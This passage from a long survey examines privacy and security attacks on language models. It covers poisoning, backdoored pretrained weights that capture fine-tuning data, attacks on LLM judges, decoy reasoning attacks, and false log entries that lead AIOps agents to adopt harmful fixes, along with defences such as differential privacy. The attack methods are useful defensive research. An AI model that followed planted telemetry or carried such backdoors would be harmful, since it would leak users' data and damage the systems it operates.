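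Poisoning can make a language model leak more about secrets in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a collection of Wikipedia text, trained a model on it, and ranked all million possible numbers by how likely each was to be the secret. Without poisoning, the right number typically ranked 9,018th. Random guessing would put it around 500,000th, so the model was already leaking a good deal. With 64 poisoned sentences in the data, the right number ranked 230th.

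For images, adding eight poisoned examples let the attack identify 59% of training members instead of 7%, at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%.

These results matter for organisations that train a model jointly under encryption, because encryption hides each party's data but doesn't stop a party from using harmful data. But attacks don't always reinforce each other. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which a backdoor made it harder to steal a copy of the model.

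Differential privacy is the main provable defence. Its limit on each record's influence holds for any set of other records, including poisoned ones.

### Corrupted pre-trained models

Many organisations download an open model and fine-tune it on their own files. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the model's supplier can tamper with its weights so that fine-tuning writes private examples into them.

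The attack relies on a simple property of a single unit in a network. The unit takes an input *x* and outputs w · x + b if that is positive, and zero otherwise. When it is active, the gradients for its weights and its bias are

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h

where *h* is the unit's output. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*. If the input is (1, 0, 1) and ∂L/∂h is 2, for example, the gradients are (2, 0, 2) and 2, and the division returns (1, 0, 1). In a normal model many inputs activate the same unit, so the gradient contains a blend of them. The attacker chooses weights that make activation rare.

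The supplier never sees these gradients, but each training step subtracts a multiple of them from the weights, so a captured input leaves a scaled copy of itself in the model. Thousands of later steps would normally blur this copy, so Feng and Tramèr designed units, called data traps, that switch off after their first capture.

They built such traps into BERT and fine-tuned it to sort questions into categories. They recovered several questions almost word for word, some with a few stray tokens at the end. Other traps captured a mixture of inputs. The traps also lowered the model's accuracy, and a trap that failed to switch off could ruin the fine-tuning, which a victim would probably notice.

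Feng and Tramèr's experiments covered full fine-tuning of classifiers, not LoRA or text generation. To recover text from BERT, the attacker also needed the fine-tuned weights. An attacker who could only query the model could still determine without error whether a chosen example had been in the fine-tuning data.

Organisations that use differential privacy often accept a privacy budget (ε) of 8 or more, on the assumption that real attacks leak much less than the theory allows. These results weaken that assumption, because the leakage measured with a tampered model came close to the theoretical limit. At an ε of 8, that limit allows an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the training data to rise by a factor of almost 3,000.

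Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used poisoned pre-trained models to strengthen membership inference, including on models that generate text. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes computed from a model's files, so that users can detect altered copies. Checksums do not protect users if the original developer is the attacker.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which a model's developer extracts queries from a customer's fine-tuning data, using only ordinary queries to the finished service. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. After a customer fine-tunes the model on new queries, it responds to the same instruction by repeating queries from the new data as well.

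Researchers tested the attack on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In realistic conditions it recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly, and up to 94.9% if the attacker knew the queries' opening words. Over 99% of these queries were not in the attacker's training data, so the model was reproducing the customer's data.

The attack depends on a default setting in some popular training software that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Turning this setting off should remove much of the leak, though it wouldn't protect private information in the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the attack by testing the model for suspicious behaviour, fine-tuning for longer, and applying differential privacy. None of these worked without a substantial loss of quality.

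### Servers that alter the shared model

A malicious server in federated learning can use the same kind of unit more easily, because it receives fresh updates every round. If only one example activates the unit, every other example's gradient for it is zero, so the summed gradient for that unit is just that one example's gradient. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum, therefore doesn't protect the participant whose example activated the unit.

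*No More Guessing* (2026) considers a server that can change the model's parameters but not its design, and participants who use what they receive without checking it. *TriShield* (2026) describes a server that plants patterns in the initial LoRA adapter to try to reconstruct training text word for word from the adapter's gradients. Adapters weaken the known passive attacks on text, but participants can't assume they also weaken attacks by a server that chooses the adapter's starting values.

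The best defence may be for participants to inspect what they receive. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, analysed these attacks from the participants' side and concluded that the attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect, especially if participants take several training steps before reporting. Basic monitoring often reveals the tampering. Kalikman and colleagues treat the honest-but-curious server as the more realistic threat, partly because a malicious server risks being discovered.

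Participants could also compare their copies of the model, which would expose a server that sends one victim a special version, but not one that sends everybody the same altered model.

### Perturbation as an optimisation problem

An adversarial perturbation is the change that does the most damage within a permitted size. For an input *x* with correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

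maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ m

where *m* is the largest change allowed. The weights θ stay fixed. For an image, *m* might be a change in brightness too small for a person to see. An attacker with the weights can compute how the loss varies with each pixel and nudge every pixel in the harmful direction.

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, since nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The attacker has to choose from a set of permitted rewordings, N(x):

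maximise L(θ; x′, y) over all x′ in N(x)

Deciding what belongs in that set is difficult. Counting changed words doesn't work well, because a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, while a single deletion can reverse it. If "no" is deleted from "The scan showed no tumour", a model is right to change its answer. Researchers can use another model to measure similarity of meaning, but that model makes mistakes too.

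Even a narrow definition leaves many versions to search. If each word in a 20-word message has ten acceptable synonyms and the attacker may replace three words, there are 1.14 million versions.

Some attacks leave the original text unchanged and add a string of odd-looking tokens after it. Any human reader would notice the addition, so whether it counts as a small change depends on whether the attacker has to fool a person as well as the model.

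### How sensitive language models are

Maloyan tested attacks on language models acting as judges, which score other models' answers. The attack combined small token changes with paraphrases, kept the versions that shifted the judge's verdict, and then varied those again, using only the judge's outputs. It succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time.

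These rates don't measure sensitivity to small changes alone, because Maloyan also counts injected commands as "input sequence variations". The theoretical part of the thesis separates the two. Maloyan proves an upper limit on a judge's vulnerability to attacks that stay close to the original input, based on how often small changes alter its decision. The thesis has no proven limit for larger rewrites, only a model fitted to experimental results.

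A majority vote among seven different models lowered the attack success rate against Gemma from 73.8% to 19.3%. Voting helps most when the judges make independent mistakes. Seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict by majority about 87% of the time. But attacks that transfer between models cause the judges to make the same mistakes, and Gemma under attack was right less than half the time. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models in the committee. The service has to run seven models for each decision, and about one attack in five still works.

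Developers can also use adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with the correct answers to the training data. This teaches a model to resist the changes it has seen but may not help with others. Vassilev and colleagues caution that most defences in this field are supported by experiments but not proven secure, so a new attack can defeat them.

### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker can also make a model slow and expensive to run instead of making it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack and note that the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. Reasoning models are an obvious target because they write out long working before they answer, and each token takes computation. The attacker maximises the number of tokens instead of the loss. The final answer can still be correct, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

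In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues placed decoy reasoning problems in text that a model would retrieve while answering someone else's question. The decoys slowed reasoning models by a factor of up to 46. Because the decoys were whole added passages, the attack is closer to prompt injection than to perturbation in the strict sense. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

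A few such requests can take up much of a service's capacity. If one request in 50 uses 46 times the normal amount of computation, the total load nearly doubles. The simplest defence is a limit on reasoning tokens. A limit of five times the normal amount would reduce the added load to 8%, but it would also cut off genuine questions that need long reasoning.

### Perturbed forecasts

Some services give a language model a series of measurements as text and ask it to predict the next values. A small change to this input is easy to define, because the attacker can be limited to altering each reading by at most *m*.

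Deliberate changes do more harm than random errors of the same size. Suppose a model's forecast is the average of the last 100 readings. If each reading has a random error of size *m*, equally likely to be positive or negative, the errors mostly cancel out and move the forecast by about *m*/10. An attacker who raises every reading by *m* moves the forecast by *m*, ten times as far.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Fuqiang Liu and colleagues used only queries to find small input changes that damaged language models' forecasts far more than random noise did. The models included forecasters built on GPT-4 and Llama.

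Smoothing the readings before they reach the model removes isolated spikes and much of the random noise. It does nothing against an attacker who shifts every reading in the same direction, because the smoothed series shifts by the same amount. A second, independent measurement of the same quantity is a better check, as long as the attacker can't alter both.

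## Language models that manage networks

Telephone and internet operators constantly collect measurements, log entries and fault reports, and some now give these to language models. The operators' long-term aim is zero-touch management, in which automated loops run a network with no manual steps. Each loop collects telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that record a system's state), works out what is wrong, changes a setting, and checks whether the change helped.

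A language model can have two roles in such a network. In one, the network hosts the model as a service for its users. Khowaja and colleagues give the example of an emergency service that fine-tunes a model on a small set of labelled examples. The private data belongs to the service's users, and the risks are the same as for any other language-model service.

In the other role, the model helps run the network. It reads telemetry and incident tickets, then recommends a change or makes it, and a wrong answer can cut people off from the network. Its inputs contain subscriber identifiers, the network's topology (how its equipment connects) and current faults.

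Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, argue for giving language models this second role. Mobile networks already use small predictive models, each trained for one task, but these can't read a manufacturer's error log and sometimes work against each other, as when one acts to save power and another to increase capacity. Gajjar and Shah want a language model to find the cause of a fault, write a script to fix it, reroute traffic and book a repair. Language models are too slow to schedule radio transmissions within milliseconds, so the small models would still do that.

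In an automated test of network equipment, filtering and structuring the logs before the model read them cut its token use by about 81%, from more than 1.6 million tokens. This result doesn't show whether the model could safely reroute traffic.

*6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) proposes a more limited arrangement in which the language model suggests actions, a policy layer checks them, and conventional network software carries them out. No single model tested was accurate enough, fast enough and able to handle enough requests, so the paper recommends different models for phones, edge computers and the core network. Spreading the work this way would also mean more machines handle the private data.

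### How much authority operators give

The industry association TM Forum rates network autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the network makes its own decisions within limits the operator sets, and people mainly handle exceptions.

Most mobile operators were at Level 2 or 3 in August 2026, according to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from the operator alliance NGMN. At these levels, automation handles tasks in separate parts of the network, AI helps people decide, and people at least approve the decisions. Operators hoped to reach Level 4 over the next few years, starting where they expected the best financial return.

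TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (March 2026) reports that many operators already declare Level 4 "in select domains". Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* names China Mobile as an early adopter that reports much lower maintenance costs and faster repairs. The two accounts are compatible because an operator can reach Level 4 for one task and stay at Level 2 for the rest. IBM's undated report *Navigating autonomous networks* puts the share of operators with highly autonomous networks at 6% and projects that 22% will reach Level 4 within three years. IBM sells to these operators, so the projection deserves some caution.

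A network's autonomy level doesn't show how much of the work a language model does, because fixed rules and conventional predictive models can also automate a great deal. NGMN expects language models to use these tools rather than replace them. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) described operators deploying AI agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. Operators still saw letting agents act without a person as a longer-term ambition. An Orange vice-president interviewed for RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) set out a similar path, in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within fixed limits.

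A model that only reads data and recommends changes can still leak whatever it reads. To damage the network through such a model, an attacker also has to get an engineer to approve a bad recommendation.

### A membership test on fine-tuned models

Khowaja and colleagues tested membership inference with the first role in mind, where the network hosts a fine-tuned model for users.

The experiments used two encoder models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and four public datasets. Three of the datasets are for sorting text into classes: Yelp reviews into five, AG's News articles into four, and film-review sentences from SST into two. The fourth, CoNLL2003, is for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text.

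To train the attack, the researchers labelled 0.15% of each dataset as "members" of the training data and took "non-members" from three other collections, AX, CoLA and IMDB. They ran the texts through the fine-tuned model and trained a five-layer neural network to separate the two groups by the model's outputs. They held back one text in six for testing.

The attack's F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.77 on SST to 0.94 on CoNLL2003. (The abstract gives a maximum success rate of 92%.) Khowaja and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which has a precision and recall of 0.5. But if half of the test texts are members, an attacker who calls every text a member has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

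F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The result on SST is therefore only 0.10 better than a guess that ignores the model.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the attack either on CoNLL2003 alone or on the other three datasets. F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.12, and the best score was 0.83. In a third experiment, the attack worked better when the Yelp model had more classes. The researchers concluded that the models memorise their fine-tuning data and are more confident about it than about other text.

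### Membership or a different kind of text

The experiment can't establish this, because the members and non-members came from different collections. CoLA, for instance, consists of short example sentences from linguistics publications. A model trained to rate Yelp reviews will probably respond differently to a restaurant review and a grammar example, even if that review wasn't in its training data. The attack could therefore score well by distinguishing between the collections, without detecting membership.

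The lowest score, for SST, fits this explanation. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and one of the non-member collections, IMDB, also consists of film reviews, so members and non-members were harder to tell apart by subject. But SST has only two classes, which leaves less information in the model's output, so either difference could explain the score. The second experiment doesn't settle the matter, since its members and non-members still came from different collections.

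A better test would be to fine-tune the model on half of the Yelp reviews and see whether the attack could distinguish those reviews from the rest. Fredrikson and colleagues did this with their survey data in 2015.

The sample may also have been very small. The English part of CoNLL2003 has about 22,000 sentences, so 0.15% is about 33, and the held-back sixth would contain five or six. Unless the percentage is a misprint, the highest score in the study was calculated from only a few member sentences.

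The experiment used no network data, and both models classify text rather than generate it. The results therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot at the edge of a mobile network, and even less about a model that reads telemetry.

Khowaja and colleagues also list other threats to language models in zero-touch networks, including poisoning, backdoors, training-data extraction, gradient leakage, model stealing, attribute inference, prompt injection and denial of service, but they tested none of these. They warn that attackers could use model inversion, poisoning, gradient leakage and adversarial attacks to disrupt services and steal users' data. Research on other systems makes that plausible, but their experiment adds no evidence for it. As defences, they propose fine-tuning on less data or for fewer rounds, and having a trust module choose between models, but they didn't test these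 either.

### False evidence in the logs

The evidence about the second role is better, although it comes from web applications. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied language-model agents that handle faults in computer systems. When such an agent receives an alert, it requests logs, metrics and traces, decides on a cause, and recommends or applies a fix. Earlier research on these agents assumed that this telemetry was trustworthy.

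An outsider can influence the telemetry without breaking into anything. Many services log failed requests, and the log entries often include text that the user sent. The attacker sends requests designed to fail, with text that gives a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "fix". The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent. The agent then reads the logs, finds an explanation that seems to match the errors, and adopts the fix.

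Pasquini and colleagues tried three kinds of harmful fix: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. They combined these with three applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), and ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

The agent chose the attacker's fix in about 90% of the 180 trials (89%, based on the 20 failed runs reported). The attack worked 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. The newer model was better at detecting that the log entries made no sense, so current models may be even more resistant.

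The attack also succeeded more often on a social network (97%) than on a hotel-booking site (82%), where the only telemetry an outsider could influence was a record of web addresses. Web address encoding garbled the attacker's text, and the agent sometimes ignored the garbled text.

The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections under the conditions that had been easiest for their own attack, and every one failed. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. A standard injection is an instruction to abandon the task, while the false log entry offers a quick way to complete it. Two detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, caught none of the false entries, and a third, from academic researchers, caught 15%.

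A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's fix. Another language model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They didn't test whether a human engineer would approve the fix. Engineers might well be fooled, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the software in use. For operators at Levels 2 and 3, how often engineers would approve the fix matters as much as the 90%.

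The attack needs a public interface and telemetry that records input from outsiders. Mobile networks plausibly have both, since customers' devices constantly send requests. But if the logs keep only short codes and numbers from those requests, a mobile network could be even harder to attack than the hotel site.

### Removing users' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the operator sends a harmless marker through every public entry point and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider could have placed text wherever the marker appears. A language model then writes a template for each type of telemetry entry, labelling the exposed fields. Once the agent is running, the defence replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder,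 so the agent can still see that 50 errors involved one user. Human engineers keep the original logs.

The defence works only if the operator knows in advance what kinds of telemetry the system produces, and if the entries have enough structure for a template to find the exposed fields. The agent must also be able to diagnose faults nearly as well without users' text.

These assumptions held in the tests. The defence needed between 12 and 132 templates per application, and no attack succeeded against it. The researchers also ran the agent three times on each of 12 tasks involving real faults, to see whether the defence made it worse at its job. The agent completed 18 of the 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it.

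The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the defence and the test attack used the same tool to find entry points. The defence would have left any entry point the tool missed unprotected, but the attack would have missed it too. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that defenders add entry points from their own knowledge of the system and check the templates by hand. They also note that the defence does not protect against an attacker who poisons the agent's other sources or tampers with its tools.

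### Joint fine-tuning on incident tickets

Suppose five operators want a model that reads an incident ticket and suggests the cause. None has enough tickets to train one alone, and none wants to show its tickets to a competitor, so they fine-tune a shared model by federated learning, and a supplier runs the server. A ticket might read: "Subscriber 4471902 has no data service. Cell Mill Lane 3 lost its link to router R12 after last night's upgrade." This ticket reveals a subscriber identifier, part of the network's topology and a fault.

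| Attack | Possible attacker | What it needs | What it could expose or disrupt | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient leakage | The supplier or one of the operators | Precise updates from small batches; for the best-tested methods, full fine-tuning | Whole tickets | Film reviews, emails and other ordinary text |
| Model inversion | Anyone who can query the finished model | Tickets that the model memorised, and usually some idea of how they begin | Equipment names and recurring faults; sometimes subscriber identifiers | Books, web text and planted secrets |
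| Poisoning | An operator, or someone who can file many tickets | Enough false tickets or a doctored update | Diagnoses at all five operators | Backdoors in general-purpose language models |
| Adversarial perturbation | Someone who can influence a ticket or a reading | Influence over what the model reads at use time | One diagnosis, or the network itself if an agent acts on it | Forecasting models; false log entries in web applications |

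None of the experiments in the last column used a communication network.

**Gradient leakage.** Suppose each ticket has 40 tokens, each operator trains on 16 tickets per round, and the model has a hidden dimension of 4,096. Each operator's update then covers 640 tokens, well within the limit of 4,096 for DAGER's span test. With full fine-tuning and one precise training step per round, the supplier could probably recover most of the text. Another operator could calculate only the combined update of the other four, but its 2,560 tokens are still within the limit. If the operators trained rank-16 adapters instead, the span test would cover about one short sentence.

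Combining the updates would do little to hide which operator a recovered ticket came from, because the ticket includes a site name. But a subscriber identifier recovered with one wrong digit points to the wrong person.

**Model inversion.** Operators that use the same ticket form would all know how each other's tickets begin. This helps with extraction, but an opening shared by thousands of tickets doesn't identify a particular one. A subscriber identifier may appear in one ticket, while a faulty router can appear in dozens. Models tend to memorise repeated text, so the network's topology is probably more exposed than any one customer's details.

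A rival that had heard rumours of an outage could also guess the wording of the ticket and use membership inference to test whether the model was trained on it. Khowaja and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this attack, but their method might detect only that the text looks like a ticket.

**Poisoning.** A dishonest operator could submit tickets that attribute faults to the wrong equipment whenever a certain router model appears. Outsiders might do the same if customers' complaints become tickets. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so the other operators' honest tickets might not weaken the attack. However, those experiments made a model comply with harmful requests, and a subtle error in fault diagnosis could be easier or harder to plant.

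An **adversarial perturbation**, in the strict sense, would be a small change to the wording of a ticket or to a measurement. The false log entries are closer to prompt injection, but they are the best available evidence of what can happen when an operations agent trusts text from outsiders.

The sanitising defence would be hard to apply here. It relies on users' text contributing little to a diagnosis, but a ticket consists largely of what people wrote about the fault. In one of NGMN's examples of Level 4 fault handling, a customer's ticket starts the process. A supervising agent interprets it and passes tasks to agents for the radio and core networks. Replacing the customer's words with a placeholder would leave the supervising agent with little to interpret.

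Gradient leakage could also help an attacker deceive an agent, though this combination is speculative. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a false explanation is more convincing to an agent when it contains accurate details about the system, but they didn't compare explanations with and without such details. An attacker who had recovered the names of a cell and its router from a gradient could put them in a false ticket to make it more believable.

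### Authority and tested safeguards

Surveys suggest that evidence from networks is scarce across the field. Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 75 works in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*. Where they found little direct evidence from 6G, they used attacks on other AI agents to suggest how an attack might spread through a network. They present these scenarios as extrapolations and don't claim that anyone has established them in deployed systems. 6G isn't finished, and Ferrag and colleagues expect it to be fully defined around 2030.

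Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, asked whether safeguards keep pace with the authority that agents receive. They describe an agent's authority at level *k* as

A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)

where *R* is the set of tools for reading data, *W* the set of tools for making changes, and *G* the checks that the agent can't bypass. (They use slightly different symbols.) A ticket model that only suggests causes has an empty *W*. If the operators let it change router settings, *W* grows, and *G* should grow with it, for example by adding human approval, a trial on a few routers and an automatic way to undo the change.

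A review of research up to August 28, 2026 found 13 operational systems. The table shows what the language model could do in each system and where researchers had evaluated it.

| What the model could do | Systems | In or connected to live operations | Only in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and summarise information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagnose faults using tools | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Propose changes or make limited ones | 5 | 1 | 4 |

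Most of the evidence from live operations concerns models that can't change anything. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it and undoing it. Only three of the 28 studies that directly evaluated language models for this kind of work were mainly about safety.

The 13 systems are an incomplete count because companies don't publish everything they run. The survey also covers computer operations as well as communication networks, and the team didn't have two people classify each study independently. An operator may have tested its safeguards thoroughly in private.

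NGMN's report suggests that operators themselves see a gap. It makes Level 4 the industry's next major target but finds that existing frameworks don't define how to manage agents' identities across different parts of a network or how to handle agent-specific security risks. The frameworks also don't adequately cover how engineers should check and override a running agent's decisions.

Many of the safeguards in these proposals are designed to stop or reverse a bad action. An operator can restore a router's old settings in minutes, but it can't reverse a leak once a competitor has read the ticket.

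## What defences must cover besides the type of data

To keep leaky models from being used, Khowaja and colleagues propose a "trust module", a program at the edge of the network that would score each fine-tuned model and choose which one to put into service. They illustrate the idea with three versions of a model for medical emergencies.

| Fine-tuning | Asks users for personal information | Performance |
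|---|---|---|
| Less data, fewer passes over it | No | 88% |
| More data, more passes | No | 89% |
| More data, more passes | Yes | 92% |

The module might select the first version, which scores four points lower on performance but has probably memorised less. The scores are illustrative, and Khowaja and colleagues did not build the module. The example also suggests that such a score could easily miss the problem. Whether a model asks for someone's age shows what data it collects, but a model that never asks personal questions can still repeat a patient's record from its training data.

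Their experiments covered only text. They expect users to want models that also handle images and audio, and they think one module for every type of data will be hard to design. They say the module must also defend against model inversion, poisoning, gradient leakage and adversarial attacks. They give this requirement only a couple of sentences, but the evidence on the individual attacks supports it.

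### Leaks that content filters miss

A content filter works on one modality at a time, searching text for phone numbers, pictures for faces or recordings for names. But private text also leaves a service in forms that contain no readable text, such as log-probabilities, message sizes, embeddings, hidden states and gradients. If a clinic fine-tunes a shared model on a message about Nadia's biopsy, the server may be able to recover her name from the clinic's update. A text filter would miss this leak because the update is a long list of decimals. An operator judging a defence therefore needs to know which leakage channel it closes and which attack it stops, as well as which modality it covers.

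Vassilev and colleagues similarly define the classes of attack in NIST's taxonomy independently of the type of data. They cite attacks on images, text, audio, video, tables of records and network traffic.

A module that vets finished models would also act too late to stop gradient leakage, which *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) classes with backdoors and poisoning as an attack that happens during training. The module could look for memorised text and perhaps for some backdoors, but the server would already have received the gradients. It could not prevent leaks that arise later either, when a customer's prompt passes through a shared cache or an eavesdropper measures the size of the answer.

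The type of data still matters. Gradient leakage has worked much better on text than on modern image models, for example. Khowaja and colleagues point out that many defences against membership inference come from research on images, and that some, such as adding noise to the input, are hard to apply to text. Models that handle several types of data are even harder to assess. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which combining images and text gave some resistance to attack, and others in which attackers succeeded by altering every type of data at once. A defence tested on images needs to be tested again on text, even if the channel and the attack are the same.

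Checking every channel separately could also be wasteful, because one guarantee can cover several. If a training process satisfies differential privacy, so does anything later computed from the trained model, a property known as post-processing. The guarantee then covers the weights, the log-probabilities and the answers, whether the model produces text or pictures. It doesn't cover a user's prompt, which was never part of the training data. An operator still has to know which data a guarantee protects and from whom.

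### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a training process that includes some randomness. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

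P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, *D* might contain Nadia's letter and *D′* might leave it out. If ε is small, training produces almost the same range of models either way, so the finished model reveals little about whether her letter was in the training data.

The δ term allows a small probability that the main limit fails. δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A process that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing each record in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.001, and on a dataset of 1,000 records it would publish one record on average.

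The next table ignores δ. It shows the most an attacker could gain when starting with either a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the data or a blind guess at a random nine-digit account number in the record.

| ε | e^ε | Confidence about membership, from 50% | Chance of producing the number, from 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 3 in a million |
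| 19.61 | about 330 million | almost 100% | about 1 in 3 |

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US Census Bureau used the last of these values for its 2020 release. These are upper limits, and real attacks often achieve much less.

An ε of 8 therefore does almost nothing to guarantee that membership stays secret, but it can still protect a long random number. Stock and colleagues make this distinction precise with a variant called Rényi differential privacy. It limits a kind of average difference between the two ranges of models to a value *d*, and a setting α, greater than 1, determines how heavily rare outcomes count in that average. If an attack would produce the secret with probability p₀ from a model that had never trained on it, then training on it can raise the probability to at most

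p₁ ≤ (e^d · p₀)^((α − 1)/α)

Suppose α is 2 and *d* is 10. For a secret of 40 random bits, p₀ is about one in a trillion, and the limit on p₁ is about 1 in 7,000. For a secret of 10 bits, the formula gives a limit above 1, so it guarantees no protection. Stock and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and found that they leaked less than the bound allowed.

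Background knowledge reduces how much of a secret an attacker has to guess. For example, someone who knows a phone number's area code has seven digits left to guess instead of ten. A diagnosis that is either positive or negative contains at most one bit of information even before the attacker knows anything about the patient, so a defence setting that protects an account number may leave a biopsy result exposed.

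### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, the training program picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient *g_i* for each example. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*:

ḡ_i = g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖ / C)

With *C* set to 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, stays the same. Clipping reduces the first example's influence from ten times that of the second to twice.

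The program adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size *L*:

g̃ = (1/L) (Σ ḡ_i + noise with standard deviation σC)

Clipping prevents any one example from changing the sum by more than *C*, and the noise is proportional to *C*, so it can hide any one example's contribution. Without clipping, an unusual record could have a gradient large enough to stand out despite the noise.

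Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. The total ε depends on δ, σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given record enters a batch.

The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. If a federated server receives clean updates and adds noise before releasing the model, the guarantee covers the model customers receive, but the server has already received the clean updates. Participants can instead add noise before sending their updates, but this reduces accuracy more. If each of 100 participants adds enough to protect its own update, the noise in the sum is ten times what a trusted server would have added.

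### Which record the guarantee protects

Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues observe in *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2024) that the research often assumes each person contributes one record, but in large datasets a person may have many. The basic guarantee weakens as a person's number of records grows. With an ε of 1 per record, a patient with eight letters in the data gets an effective ε of 8, so the limit on how much their letters can change the probability of any output rises from a factor of 2.7 to 2,981. A developer can instead define the guarantee per person, which requires limiting each person's total contribution and usually means adding more noise.

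It is often unclear whose record a piece of text is. A daughter's message may mention her father's illness, so deleting or protecting the father's own messages wouldn't cover it. In the incident-ticket example, a guarantee for each ticket could protect a subscriber who appears in one ticket, but it would give little protection to details about a faulty router that appears in dozens.

The same arithmetic limits how well differential privacy protects against poisoning. With an ε of 1, one poisoned record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e, but for 250 records the limit is e^250, which is too large to be useful. Differential privacy still limits what the model reveals about each honest record.

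Differential privacy has other gaps that don't depend on the number of records. Vassilev and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent model stealing, because it protects the training data, not the model. It has also done badly against property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. It can't prevent inferences like those in the warfarin attack either, which worked almost as well on people outside the training data.

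### What differential privacy costs

Noise makes a model less accurate, and operators often respond by choosing a large ε. Cummings and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 workshop of specialists from companies, universities and public bodies, write that many large deployments ended up with settings that provide little or no meaningful privacy.

Fine-tuning is the easier case. Stock and colleagues cite work from 2021 that fine-tuned models of 50 to 300 million parameters to competitive accuracy with an ε of 3 or 8. Adapters can help because they leave fewer numbers to add noise to. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *SHE-LoRA* that multiplying LoRA's two matrices together amplifies the noise and can make training less stable.

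The loss of performance from differential privacy is clearer in pre-training. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets much less protection.

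DP-SGD also takes more computing. Processors for machine learning are fast partly because they combine many examples in one calculation. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient first, so a simple program can't combine them this way. Cummings and colleagues say that better programs avoid much of the slowdown, but writing them takes expertise.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing a model as well as calculating its ε, for instance with canaries. A successful attack proves that the model leaks at least as much as the attack revealed. But Cummings and colleagues stress that a failed attack gives little evidence about whether others would succeed, so an audit can show that a privacy guarantee is wrong but can't take the place of one.

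### Secure aggregation

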